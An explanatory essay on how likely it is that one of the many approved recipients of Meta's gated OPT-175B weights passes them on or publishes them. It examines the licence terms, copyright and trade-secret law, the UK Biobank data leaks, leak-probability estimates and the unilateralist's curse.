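# The risk that an approved researcher passes on or publishes a gated language model

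## OPT-175B and the decision to share weights only with approved researchers

In a gated release, an AI developer gives a model's files only to applicants it has approved, usually under a licence that limits their use to research. This is more open than keeping the model on the developer's own computers and letting people use it over the internet, but less open than putting the files on a public website for anyone to download. Approved applicants receive the complete files, so any of them can give the files to someone who hasn't been approved or post them publicly, and the developer has no technical means of preventing this.

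An early and well-documented case is OPT-175B, a large language model that Meta released in this way in May 2022.

### What a holder of the weights can do

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates what text is likely to follow. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters, which start out random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a document, and a procedure adjusts the weights to make the actual next fragment slightly more probable. This repeats over billions of fragments. Nearly all the difference between a trained model and an untrained one is in the values of the weights, so anyone who has them, the code to run them and suitable hardware can use the model.

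Meta's team trained OPT-175B, which has 175 billion weights, on 992 Nvidia A100 chips, as described in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. The trained weights take up about 350 gigabytes, at two bytes each. According to a guide from Alpa, an open-source system for running very large models across many chips, the files from Meta arrive in 992 pieces, which the user then joins together. The download is tedious, but the result fits on an ordinary disk. The root of the problem is that someone with the files can copy, for almost nothing, a model that would cost a great deal to train again.

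OpenAI, by contrast, never gave out the weights of GPT-3, which OPT-175B was designed to imitate. It sold access through an API, which let customers send text to the company's servers and get text back. OpenAI could review what customers planned to build, monitor use and limit how much text each account generated. Customers could adapt GPT-3 to a task, but only by the procedure OpenAI offered. They could not remove a layer of the network or see the intermediate values it computed while producing an answer.

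None of those limits apply to a person who has the weights. They can run the model unobserved, copy it, retrain it on any text for any purpose, and examine how it works internally. Many researchers want to do the last of these, and the OPT paper illustrates why. Zhang and colleagues tested OPT-175B and GPT-3 on recognising hate speech, and OPT-175B did considerably better, scoring 0.812 against 0.672 on one version of the test, where 1 is perfect. They suspected that part of the gap might come from safety controls that OpenAI had added around GPT-3, which would mean they were no longer measuring the original model, but they couldn't check because they could only use GPT-3 through the API.

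A person who could never run OPT-175B could still have leaked it, because passing on the files takes only a disk and an internet connection. Running the model takes about 350 gigabytes of memory on graphics chips, which in 2022 meant a small cluster. Meta gave a figure of 16 Nvidia V100 chips, and Alpa's developers calculated 22 of the lower-memory version. A university department might have had that many, but most individuals did not.

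### Why Meta put a gate on the largest model

Zhang and colleagues wanted to replicate GPT-3. In their own tests, OPT-175B roughly matched it on ten standard language tasks and did worse on three, while both models gave erratic results on another three. They gave two reasons for sharing the weights with outsiders. Only a few rich laboratories had full access to a model of this size, so no one else could study its biases and failures directly. Sharing the weights would also save the energy that other groups would use to train their own replicas. Zhang and colleagues estimated the carbon emissions from developing OPT-175B at 75 tons, or about twice that with preliminary experiments and downtime included, and cited an estimate of 500 tons for GPT-3.

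The team limited access so that researchers could measure the model's limitations before any broader commercial deployment. The test results gave the team reason for caution, since OPT-175B was more likely to produce toxic text than either GPT-3 or Google's PaLM. The team had deliberately applied none of the known remedies because it wanted a faithful replica. It called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". Meta AI's announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022), gives the purpose of the non-commercial licence as "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse."

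Meta did not present OPT-175B as too dangerous for outsiders to have, but it accepted that some harm was possible. Joelle Pineau, then managing director of Meta AI, spoke of a "non-zero risk" of harm and of damage to reputation, according to Slator's *Meta open sources its latest large language model*. In the same article, Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said harmful text could also come from the applications that researchers built on top of the model. Screening the researchers would not prevent that. Still, the restriction looks mostly like an attempt to decide who worked on the model first, and a leak would have defeated that aim at once. Whether a leak would also have done much damage depends on what else people could get.

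Meta trained eight smaller versions of OPT on the same data, from 125 million weights up to 66 billion, and let anyone download them without applying. The purpose was to let researchers study the effect of scale alone. The 66-billion version came out a little after the others, in June 2022, and Weights & Biases' *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available* confirmed that it required no access request. OPT-175B carried the same licence as the smaller versions, but a person at Meta had to approve each applicant before they could get the files.

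Zhang and colleagues give no threshold of danger to justify releasing the 66-billion-parameter model openly while restricting the 175-billion-parameter one. A rejected applicant could still download a model from the same family with more than a third as many weights. The restriction withheld only the extra ability of the largest version and the chance to study a model as large as GPT-3.

### The screening and the recipients

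Meta offered access to academic researchers, people affiliated with government and civil society organisations, and industrial research laboratories. Applicants filled in a form with fields for affiliation, intended use and previous related publications. According to Meta AI's progress report of 26 July 2022, *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B*, Meta opened access gradually and gave high priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used a university or industrial laboratory email address, and described their planned research in detail. Each request was then checked by hand to confirm that its information was consistent and accurate. Successful applicants received a link to download the model.

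These checks on applicants' identity and stated intentions are sensible. They would stop an anonymous prankster and probably most people with openly commercial plans. All the checks Meta described take place before the download, and the report mentions none on how an applicant would store the files or who else in the building could read them.

By the date of that report, twelve weeks after the announcement, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for OPT-175B. Meta had granted access to 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial research laboratories. Meta did not break down the remaining entities, nearly 290 of them, any further. There was roughly one approval for every seven requests, but the other requests had not necessarily been rejected, since Meta was still granting access in stages and planned to continue.

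The planned uses included protein design, proofs of mathematical theorems, translation for languages with little written material, content moderation, and quantum physics. So many of the recipients were not specialists in language models, and they would have had no particular connection to Meta or to each other.

An approved "entity" may be one person or a laboratory with dozens of staff and a changing population of students. Under the copy of the contract in ScanCode LicenseDB's *OPT-175B License Agreement*, the party that accepts the terms can be the individual who signs, or an employer or other organisation on whose behalf the individual signs. A single approval could therefore put the weights on a shared server that many people could read. Meta published no count of people with access, and probably could not have produced one. Because 668 is the number of approvals, it is closer to a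 minimum for the number of people with access than to an estimate of it.

### Diffusion, and a mechanism that Cottier's study left out

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarises a 2022 study by the researcher Ben Cottier of how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread between organisations. In the study, diffusion means the spread of the products of AI research, including trained models, code, datasets and ideas about methods, among different actors. The definition deliberately includes products that are similar but not identical. A company that builds its own rough equivalent of GPT-3 counts as a case of diffusion just as much as one that obtains a copy, because both end up with something that does about the same job.

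Cottier looked at four mechanisms by which language models spread. In open publication, the developers make their work available to anyone, or someone else does so with their permission. In replication, another group trains a model of the same design from scratch, and its test scores come within two percentage points of the original's. In incremental research, a group makes a small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result. In multiple discovery, two groups arrive at the same result independently.

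Cottier (2022), in *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, found nine GPT-3-class models that developers had built through incremental research before OPT-175B. None of those developers had made the weights widely accessible. He judged that more organisations and people had probably obtained OPT-175B from Meta than had ever built a model of this class. He therefore called open publication the new prevailing way for such models to spread, but qualified this with "somewhat". The qualification seems right, because a model that 668 approved entities can download is not public in the ordinary sense.

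The study set aside espionage and leaks by laboratory staff because neither seemed to have played a part so far. Cottier had come across no leaked or stolen model in this class, and two people who worked on security at the AI company Anthropic could not think of one either. That is a fair reason to spend research time elsewhere, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing had leaked, because if one laboratory quietly gives its copy to another, an outsider may find no trace of it.

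It also leaves a gap for gated releases. When an approved researcher posts the weights without permission, that is not open publication as Cottier defines it, and the other three mechanisms do not cover it because nobody trains anything. Discussing OPT-175B, he noted that anyone with access could apparently pass the weights to someone else or make them available for everyone to download, and that the model could then spread further. He was not sure whether the licence forbade this, and he was only 60% confident that nobody had yet published the weights.

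### Four different acts

People tend to say "leak" for several things that have quite different consequences. With OPT-175B it helps to keep four acts apart.

An approved recipient might give the weights to another approved recipient. Suppose two universities have passed Meta's screening, and one has already joined the 992 pieces and converted them into a more convenient format. According to Alpa's instructions, the conversion takes about an hour and requires a machine with about 700 GB of RAM, so the second university has a reason to ask for the converted files. Sharing them wouldn't give the model to anyone who couldn't already get it from Meta. But Meta would know less about where each copy came from, which could matter if one later became public.

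An approved recipient may instead give the weights to someone the developer has not approved, such as a collaborator at another institution, a student who has moved to a company, or a friend. This is as easy as the first act and looks the same from outside, but the new holder has not been screened, may never have seen the licence, and can pass the files on again. Both private acts are forms of onward transfer, and the developer will normally learn of neither unless somebody tells it.

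Unilateral publication, which Cottier calls unilateral open-sourcing, is a larger step. One holder puts the weights where anyone can download them, without the developer's consent. The gate then no longer controls who can get the model. The developer may get the original posting removed, but it cannot recall copies people have already made. Publication is also the only one of the four that needs just one willing person to give everyone access.

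Finally, a recipient can keep the weights and run a public service on them. Outsiders type in text and get back the model's output, much as with OpenAI's API, except that a recipient runs the service instead of the developer. The users get no files, so they cannot copy the model, retrain it or examine its internals, and they lose access if the operator switches off the server. But they can use the model even though the developer has screened none of them.

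Some time in 2022 the team behind Alpa put OPT-175B on a public web page, *Free, Unlimited OPT-175B Text Generation*. The model ran on older hardware from two sponsors: the Sky Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi that specialises in AI. The page had a text box and three settings, and invited amateurs to play with the model. It warned that the model might generate something offensive and that "No safety measures are in place as a free service."

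Alpa did not distribute the weights of the largest model. Its guide directed readers to Meta's request form and noted that Meta's licence governed the use of the weights. The guide also explained how to set up a website like Alpa's, which took two commands once the files were in place, so any other recipient of the weights with enough hardware could have set one up. Whether a free public text generator counts as research use depends on the terms of the licence. Visitors to Alpa's website could generate text with OPT-175B without a publication record, an institutional email address or a research plan, the three things Meta gave priority to when people requested the model itself.

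## What the licence let a recipient do

A recipient of OPT-175B accepted a contract with Meta by clicking "I Accept" or by using the files. The contract gave each recipient a right to distribute the model, and it has no confidentiality clause and no sentence forbidding recipients to give the weights to anyone else. But Meta put conditions on the right to distribute, and it is hard to tell how much of that right is left once they apply.

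### A right to distribute that is "personal to you"

The contract, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces in full, lets the recipient copy the software, "distribute" it and make derivative works, such as modified versions, but only for "your non-commercial research purposes". The licence is "personal to you", non-transferable and non-sublicensable. Sublicensing means giving somebody else permission under your own licence. If a recipient tries this without Meta's written consent, the sublicence is void and the recipient's own licence ends at once.

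Anyone who distributes copies must include the licence and a one-line notice naming Meta as the copyright holder. The recipient also promises not to use or distribute the model, or help third parties do so, for commercial or "production" purposes, for military or nuclear work, for surveillance or biometric processing, or in any way that breaks the law or infringes other people's rights. Any breach ends the licence automatically, and Meta can also end it at any time by giving notice.

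Cottier could not tell whether these terms forbade passing on or publishing the weights. He correctly pointed out that the restrictions prohibit copying for certain purposes and copying without the copyright notice, but not all copying. The grant itself is harder to interpret, because it uses both "distribute" and "personal to you" within a few lines.

The argument that the licence allowed sharing starts from the word "distribute", which in copyright law means giving copies to other people. Meta didn't have to include that word, and a duty to enclose the licence with every distributed copy makes little sense if recipients may never distribute one. Under the enclosed licence, a person accepts the terms by using the software, so a colleague who receives the weights with the licence could perhaps accept Meta's offer directly, without anyone sublicensing the weights.

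On the opposing view, a colleague who gets a copy from an approved researcher has no permission even to run it, since running a model means copying its weights into a computer's memory. Meta checked each applicant by hand, which would have been pointless if anyone with a copy could get a licence just by running it. The permission covers "your" research, meaning the research of the person who signed. The contract defines the software as what Meta makes available, and the colleague's copy comes from the researcher. Some open-source licences, such as the GNU General Public License, expressly give everyone who receives a copy a licence from the original author. Meta's has no such clause, and Meta reserves every right it does not expressly grant.

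Both arguments may be right, because the first is mainly about the sender and the second about the receiver. A laboratory could send a copy to a research partner without breaching its licence, but the partner would get no rights of its own and could use the copy only as part of the laboratory's project. This is probably the most natural reading, though the arrangement is odd and Meta never stated it explicitly.

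Two definitions add to the uncertainty. The contract defines the software it covers as any "computer program, algorithm, source code, object code, or software", with no mention of weights or parameters. Meta obviously meant to include them, and a court would probably agree, but the terms read as if they were written for ordinary software. The grant also depends on compliance with the "Documentation", which includes any written information from Meta about the software. A line beside the download link telling recipients not to share the files might therefore have been enough to forbid sharing.

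### The four acts under these terms

Two approved universities may share converted files with each other. Each has its own licence from Meta, and converting the files at most creates a derivative work, which the licence allows. The sender only has to include the licence and the notice.

Whether a recipient may send the weights to an unapproved person depends largely on why that person wants them. If a former student wants them for a company's product, the sender would be assisting commercial use, which is a clear breach. If a collaborator elsewhere needs them for a joint paper, the sender is distributing the model for its own research and is probably within the terms. The case is harder if an outside academic wants them for an unrelated project. That project is non-commercial research, but it isn't the sender's, and the contract doesn't make clear whether helping another scientist counts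 as the sender's own research purpose.

Someone who anonymously publishes only the model files breaches the licence by leaving out its text and the notice. A more careful researcher might post the weights with both enclosed, so that others could check a published result, and could argue that the purpose was research throughout. But a download page open to everyone also helps companies and people in embargoed countries, whatever the terms of the enclosed licence. A court would probably find this a breach too, though it would have to decide what "assist" means in the licence. A very broad meaning would make a sender responsible for almost anything a stranger later did with a copy.

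Visitors to Alpa's public website received no files, so the question there is whether the licence let Alpa use the model this way. A paid service would plainly have been commercial. Alpa charged nothing, and showing that a system for running large models works is arguably part of researching such systems. But Meta also ruled out "production purposes", and in software "production" usually means serving real users rather than testing. A website that offers the public unlimited text generation looks a good deal like production, but Meta did not define the term, so neither side has a decisive argument. The restrictions also cover the text that the model produces, so a visitor who put some of it in an advertisement might have caused a problem for Alpa.

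### Gates that record consent

Meta released LLaMA, its next major family of language models, to approved researchers in February 2023. The *LLaMA License Agreement* repeats the OPT-175B terms almost word for word, including the right to distribute and the "personal to you" sentence. Another sentence or two could have resolved most of the questions these terms raise.

The main addition in the LLaMA licence is an export clause, which bars a recipient from providing the model, directly or indirectly, to people or countries that export law prohibits, or to anyone on a government list of restricted parties. A researcher can check a known colleague against these restrictions before sending the files, but someone who posts them publicly can't check who downloads them, and they will almost certainly reach somebody on a list. Publishing LLaMA was therefore more clearly a breach than publishing OPT-175B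 would have been, though whether researchers could share the model privately remained as unclear as before.

With Llama 2, in July 2023, Meta began letting users pass on copies. Users still clicked to accept a licence, but its first section was headed "License Rights and Redistribution", a heading that also appears in Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* from 2025. Both licences are still "non-transferable", so that word can hardly have been what prevented sharing under the older terms. It means that users cannot hand over their own position in the contract, and giving away a copy of a file does not do that. Meta dropped "non-sublicensable" from the newer grants.

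In October 2026, Swiss public institutions released the weights of Apertus 1.5, a pair of models, under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them, commercially or not. Users still have to go through a gate on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to download the weights. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) explains that the gate records the user's agreement to an acceptable-use policy and gives the project a way to send updates to people who deploy the models.

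This gate is very different from the one around OPT-175B, which Meta used to decide who could hold the model. The Apache licence lets people copy Apertus to another website, and doing so gives others nothing they could not already get. The project loses only its record of those who download the copy and its contact with them, because they have not agreed to a policy and will not hear about updates.

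It is also doubtful whether the policy binds the people who do agree to it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for limits on use. The licence grants broad rights unconditionally, does not require anyone to accept it, and lists every condition on redistribution. A separate policy restricting use conflicts with that grant, and the grant often overrides it.

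But another of their objections does not apply to Apertus. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a website merely links to, without evidence that the user knew of them, and a gate's record of consent is such evidence. Few developers even have a policy. Chae and colleagues found one for 21.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Xu and colleagues describe what the project does and do not claim that it is legally sufficient.

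Apertus briefly had a gate of the older kind. In the month before release, about 50 engineers and experts from 15 organisations tested the weights. If one of them had published the files, the public would have had the models a few weeks early.

### Enforcing the contract against a recipient

If a recipient had published OPT-175B, the licence would have ended automatically. This would have achieved little, because the licence does not require anyone to delete their files when it ends.

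Meta could then have sued the recipient for breach of contract, under Californian law and in San Mateo County, as the contract provides. It would first have had to trace the copy to the recipient, but proving that a contract existed would then have been fairly easy, since the recipient had clicked to accept it. Recovering much money would have been harder. Meta gave the model away, so it would have struggled to put a figure on its loss, and an individual researcher could not have paid much anyway. The contract also obliges recipients to cover Meta's costs if their violation leads to a claim against the company. A university's lawyers would take that obligation seriously, but a doctoral student might never read it.

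A defendant could also argue that federal copyright law preempts, or overrides, the contract claim. Contract law in the United States is state law, and federal copyright law preempts state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Preemption is meant to stop companies from using contracts to recreate exclusive rights that Congress chose not to give them, but courts disagree about how far it goes. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) examines this argument at length.

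In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract is not equivalent to copyright, because it binds only the parties to it. Many courts follow that decision. But in 2022 another appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a song lyrics website, that Google had broken its terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its terms were an attempt to control copying, which copyright law governs. In 2024 William Alsup, a federal judge in northern California, dismissed a similar claim by the social network X against a company that collected and sold public posts. He objected to terms imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and distinguished them from an individually negotiated contract between "two sophisticated parties". The OPT-175B licence falls somewhere between those two kinds of agreement, because Meta chose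 its recipients one by one but gave them all the same form.

Henderson and Lemley think that promises about harmful use, such as not impersonating real people, have a better chance of surviving preemption by copyright law, because they protect something other than control over copies. By the same reasoning, a promise not to distribute the weights, which a developer would most need after a leak, may be one of the easiest to attack, because copyright already covers copying and distribution. Nobody knows how a court would rule. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, in late 2024, no developer had yet sued for damages or an order enforcing its terms of use.

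### Copyright in the weights, and people who signed nothing

A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Most of what Meta could do about a stranger who downloaded a leaked copy therefore depends on whether model weights are protected by copyright, which can be enforced against anyone. The OPT-175B contract leaves this open, because it grants rights under "Meta's copyright interests" without defining them.

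Henderson and Lemley conclude that American copyright probably does not protect weights. It requires a human author, and a training procedure sets the billions of numbers in a model. The developers choose the data and the method, but this is more like instructing a commissioned artist than painting the picture. The law also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a procedure for turning an input into an output.

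The best counterargument is that courts protect compiled software, which is also an unreadable string of numbers. Henderson and Lemley answer that a compiler translates code that a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. They also doubt that a developer can claim the weights as a compilation of training data, because developers rarely own the data, and gathering whatever is available online takes little creativity. Meta would have had particular trouble claiming a compilation, since it announced that it had trained OPT-175B on publicly available datasets. Copyright probably does protect the code that runs a model, but other people can write their own code. Alpa, for example, ran OPT-175B on its own system.

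Legal opinion since then has mostly agreed. The US chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), which the law firm Sidley Austin updated in September 2026, calls weights "unlikely to be copyrightable" and notes that no US decision has squarely established copyright in them. Chae and colleagues also find no settled precedent. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the open-source community has not agreed on whether its standard licences can govern weights.

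European law could differ, because the EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, and the United States has no equivalent. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* discusses whether this right might cover model weights.

If copyright doesn't protect model weights, the argument that an unapproved holder "has no rights" is much weaker, because Meta has no exclusive right to the weights and the holder doesn't need its permission. The holder could still be bound by contract if they had clearly seen the terms and then used the model, since using the software counts as acceptance. A leaker who includes the licence with the files therefore makes it easier for Meta to bind the people who download them than one who removes it.

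The weights may also contain other people's copyrighted work, because language models can memorise passages from their training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if the weights contain a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, then everyone who copies the model also copies that work, including anyone who only downloads it. The copyright holders could then object to a leaked copy even if Meta could not, and they could also object to Meta's own copy.

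A developer can still send takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets a copyright owner ask a website to remove infringing material. Websites often comply without investigating whether the copyright is valid, so a notice can get files removed quickly from large, cooperative hosts. But the notices rely on the same uncertain copyright, and a person who receives one can contest it, as some did when Meta sent notices about LLaMA in 2023.

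Chambers lists trade secret law alongside contract as the main protection for weights in practice. Under trade secret law, an owner may sue even someone who signed nothing, if that person acquired the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from someone who broke a duty of secrecy. But the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, such as encryption, restricted access and confidentiality terms, and the protection ends once the information is generally known. Meta had given OPT-175B to 668 entities within twelve weeks, with a right to distribute it and no duty of secrecy, so Meta would have had a weak claim even before a leak. A developer that wants this remedy needs a confidentiality clause in the contract before the first download.

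## Why one recipient among many is enough

A confidentiality clause lets a developer sue after a leak, but no court can recover the copies that strangers have already downloaded. The likelihood of a leak therefore matters a good deal. If a developer shares a model with one laboratory, that likelihood depends on one group's honesty and computer security. A leak can be likely when hundreds of laboratories have the model, even if nearly all of them behave well.

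Every recipient holds a complete copy of the weights, so any one of them can publish the model without the others' help or agreement. If 667 of the 668 entities that Meta AI had approved by July 2022 had refused to post OPT-175B, the last one could still have posted it. Publication is also permanent, because the developer can't recall copies that people have made. The outcome therefore depends on the least restrained or least careful recipient, and the developer can learn very little about the risk from how a typical recipient behaves.

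The least certain of these premises is that publication is permanent. If a website removes the files before anyone finishes downloading them, the posting does no lasting harm. But a decision to keep the weights private is even less permanent, because a recipient who decides against publishing this year could still publish next year, and the OPT-175B licence never required anyone to delete their copy.

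One recipient is therefore enough to make the model public. How likely it is that one will do so depends partly on how leaks happen.

### Intent, carelessness and theft

A recipient may publish the weights on purpose, either because they think everyone should have the model or for money, attention or revenge. A recipient may also expose the weights by accident, for example by leaving them in an online folder that anyone can open. An intruder may steal them from a recipient's computers, which the developer did not choose and cannot inspect. Theft does not always lead to publication, because the thief may keep the weights or sell them privately.

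Health research has a longer record of this kind of sharing than AI does. In June 2026 UK Biobank (2026), a charity that holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, reported on a leak of its data. From 2012 it had let approved researchers download these records, without names or addresses, under a contract that required them to delete the data when their project ended. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data, and about 700 have not confirmed that they deleted it.

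Carelessness caused many of the exposures. Journals often require researchers to publish their analysis code, and some researchers posted volunteers' records along with their code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that the charity had to issue at least 80 takedown notices. One file listed hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people.

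The leak of UK Biobank data in April 2026 was deliberate. The British minister Ian Murray (2026) said in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that sellers on a Chinese online marketplace had advertised the data in three listings, and that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. It linked one listing to a postgraduate researcher and another to a temporary employee, at two different hospitals. It had approved both hospitals' projects, but according to the hospitals, neither person was registered to use the data, and each had got in through a registered colleague's account. UK Biobank could not check these explanations independently.

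Hackers played no part in that leak. UK Biobank nevertheless ordered a review of its defences, because outsiders had broken into other healthcare organisations.

Model weights are harder to publish by accident than health records. A researcher might not notice a table of diagnoses in a folder of code before uploading it, but hardly anyone would upload 350 gigabytes of weights in 992 pieces without meaning to. A careless leak of weights would more probably start with an unprotected server or a shared password. The comparison with health records holds better for deliberate leaks, since a large approved institution always contains people the data's owner has never heard of.

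### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that each of n recipients has the same chance, p, of letting the weights become public during a year, by any of these routes, and that what happens at one recipient has no bearing on the others. A single recipient then keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. The chance that at least one copy becomes public is whatever remains:

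P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Nobody has measured p for OPT-175B, so the chances in the left-hand column below are only illustrations.

| Yearly chance per recipient | 10 recipients, one year | 668 recipients, one year | 668 recipients, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 6% | 28% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 49% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | over 99% | over 99% |

A recipient with a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights each year is reliable by most standards, but with 668 such recipients, the odds of at least one leak within a year are about even. To keep the yearly chance of a leak below 1%, each recipient's chance would have to be below about 1 in 66,000. A release to a handful of partners, such as OpenAI's early sharing of GPT-2, can stay under the same limit with much less reliable recipients. The five-year column assumes that recipients' behaviour stays the same, so it probably overstates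 the risk for an old model that people no longer care about.

UK Biobank's experience gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. More than 22,000 researchers have used its data, so 80 takedown notices come to about one for every 275 researchers. If a typical researcher held the data for three years, the standard length of a project, that is about one notice per 800 researchers per year. The true rate could easily be several times higher or lower, because some exposures may never have been found and one person may have caused several notices. Model weights are also harder to upload by accident than data. Still, the estimate suggests that 1 in 1,000 is not absurdly pessimistic for academic researchers.

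Some recipients are much more likely to leak the weights than others. Suppose 667 recipients each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, and one more, who keeps the weights on an open server, has a 1 in 5 chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 21%. Without the careless recipient, it would be under 1%. A developer would gain more by finding that recipient than by making all the others twice as careful.

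### The unilateralist's curse

So far p has covered every kind of leak. Deliberate publication is more complicated, because a group of recipients will publish too often even if they all want to do the right thing.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why with an imagined group of scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help people develop defences or help someone make a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. All of the scientists care about the common good, but they disagree about what would serve it, and the most optimistic person's opinion determines the outcome.

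The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions. Some bidders overestimate what an item is worth and others underestimate it, and the one with the highest estimate wins and tends to overpay. Similarly, when any member of a group can take an action alone, whoever acts tends to be the person who most overestimated its value. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest will usually be too high, and the error grows with the number of people.

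In the model, an action has a true value V*, which is negative if the action does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates that value with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. One person mistakenly takes a harmful action with probability 1 − F(−V*), and at least one of the N does so with probability 1 − F(−V*)^N. This is the same formula as for at least one leak, except that p is now the probability that one person makes an honest misjudgement.

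Bostrom and colleagues measure an action's harm in standard deviations of the error in people's judgments of it. One standard deviation is roughly the size of a typical mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve and the action is harmful by one standard deviation, the chance that at least one of four people takes it is about 50%.

Publishing a model might be much more clearly harmful than that. If it is harmful by three standard deviations, a single recipient would misjudge it with probability 0.00135, or about once in 740 cases. Among 668 recipients who judge independently, the chance that at least one misjudges it is about 59%.

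The chance that someone publishes depends heavily on how harmful publication really is. It is about 2% when the harm is four standard deviations and practically 100% when it is two. The curse therefore matters most when an action is harmful but a sensible person could still think otherwise. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove that the chance climbs towards certainty as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how wrong people can be and the harm lies beyond it. In that case nobody makes the mistake, however large the group. This exception did not apply to publishing OPT-175B, because many thoughtful researchers believed that large models should be public.

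### How well the assumptions hold

The assumption that recipients err independently is the easiest to attack. Recipients read the same papers, attend the same conferences and worry about the same things, so their mistakes will tend to coincide. If all 668 made exactly the same error, they would behave like one person, and the chance that someone publishes would fall from 59% to 0.135%. The real chance must lie between these figures. If half of the variance in each recipient's error comes from a source they all share, it is about 15%, which is much lower than 59% but still about a hundred times the chance for a single recipient. Correlated mistakes also come in clusters, so there will be fewer cases in which anyone publishes, but more recipients will want to publish in each.

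A developer can also choose careful people. If screening cut each recipient's yearly chance of leaking the model from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the overall chance would fall from 49% to 6%. But publication records and university email addresses, which Meta looked for, don't show who secures their server or who believes strongly in open science. A distinguished researcher may well be more confident than most people in their own judgement. UK Biobank reviewed every research project before approving access, but people at approved hospitals still offered the data for sale.

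Reputation and the law probably deter more people than screening excludes. A university researcher who published the weights under their own name would risk a lawsuit and the trust of every company that might share a model with them. The value of p may well be tiny for a recipient tempted to publish openly. But someone who posts the files anonymously runs much less risk, unless the developer can tell whose copy it was. The threat of punishment also does little to stop a thief from taking a recipient's copy. It can make recipients more careful with passwords, but only if they think about the danger in advance.

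The simple calculation is too optimistic because it treats each approved entity as one person, when an entity may be a whole laboratory. If each of the 668 entities gave five people access, and each person had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of leaking the model, the overall chance would be 28% instead of 6%. Multiplying by five may overstate the effect, because colleagues supervise each other and some of them would never touch the files. On the other hand, the two people whom the hospitals blamed for the Biobank listings would not have appeared on any list of authorised users.

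These points make any single percentage unreliable. They could reduce the chance of deliberate publication to well below 59%, but they do much less to reduce the chance of an accident or a theft. With hundreds of recipients, the overall chance stays small only if p is very low, and a developer has no good way to check that it is.

### If publication would do good

Everything above assumes that publication is harmful. Many people thought wider access to models like OPT-175B would do good, and if they are right, the mistake to worry about is excessive caution. Meta AI itself argued that restricted access was holding back work on bias and toxicity. BigScience, an open research collaboration, released a model of about the same size to everyone in July 2022 because universities, non-profits and smaller companies found such models hard to study or even use. In *Publication decisions for large language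 models*, part of his 2022 study, Cottier guessed that wide access to these two models would at least double the amount of relevant research.

In the curse model, V* is positive when publication is beneficial, and the weights then stay private only if every recipient wrongly thinks that publishing would do harm. With 668 independent recipients this is practically impossible, even if the benefit is small. Recipients who act on their own judgement will therefore almost always publish a language model that ought to be public, but they will also publish many that ought not to be. The curse model implies that giving a language model to hundreds of people who can each publish it comes close to deciding in favour of publication, whatever its merits, though it gives no reason to think that publication is harmful.

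Too much caution becomes a problem when each person has a veto. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling, and cite the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, any one of which can block a resolution. The mathematics is the same with the sign reversed. If Meta had agreed to publish OPT-175B only once all 668 recipients consented, and publication was beneficial by three standard deviations, the chance that at least one of them wrongly refused would have been 59%.

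Meta could also decide alone to keep OPT-175B off the public internet, and it had commercial and reputational interests of its own. A recipient who believed that Meta was wrong could reasonably ask why the company's estimate should count for more than theirs. The unilateralist's curse gives recipients a reason to doubt their own judgement when hundreds of equally informed people have the same files and none of them has published, but it doesn't give them a reason to trust the developer's judgement in particular.

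### What a well-meaning recipient should do

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone who can act alone for the common good should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They describe three ways to do this.

The simplest remedy is for recipients to talk to each other. If they all share their evidence and reasoning, the person most optimistic about releasing the model may discover what they had missed. This would be difficult for hundreds of recipients in 49 countries who mostly didn't know each other, and they may still disagree after a thorough discussion.

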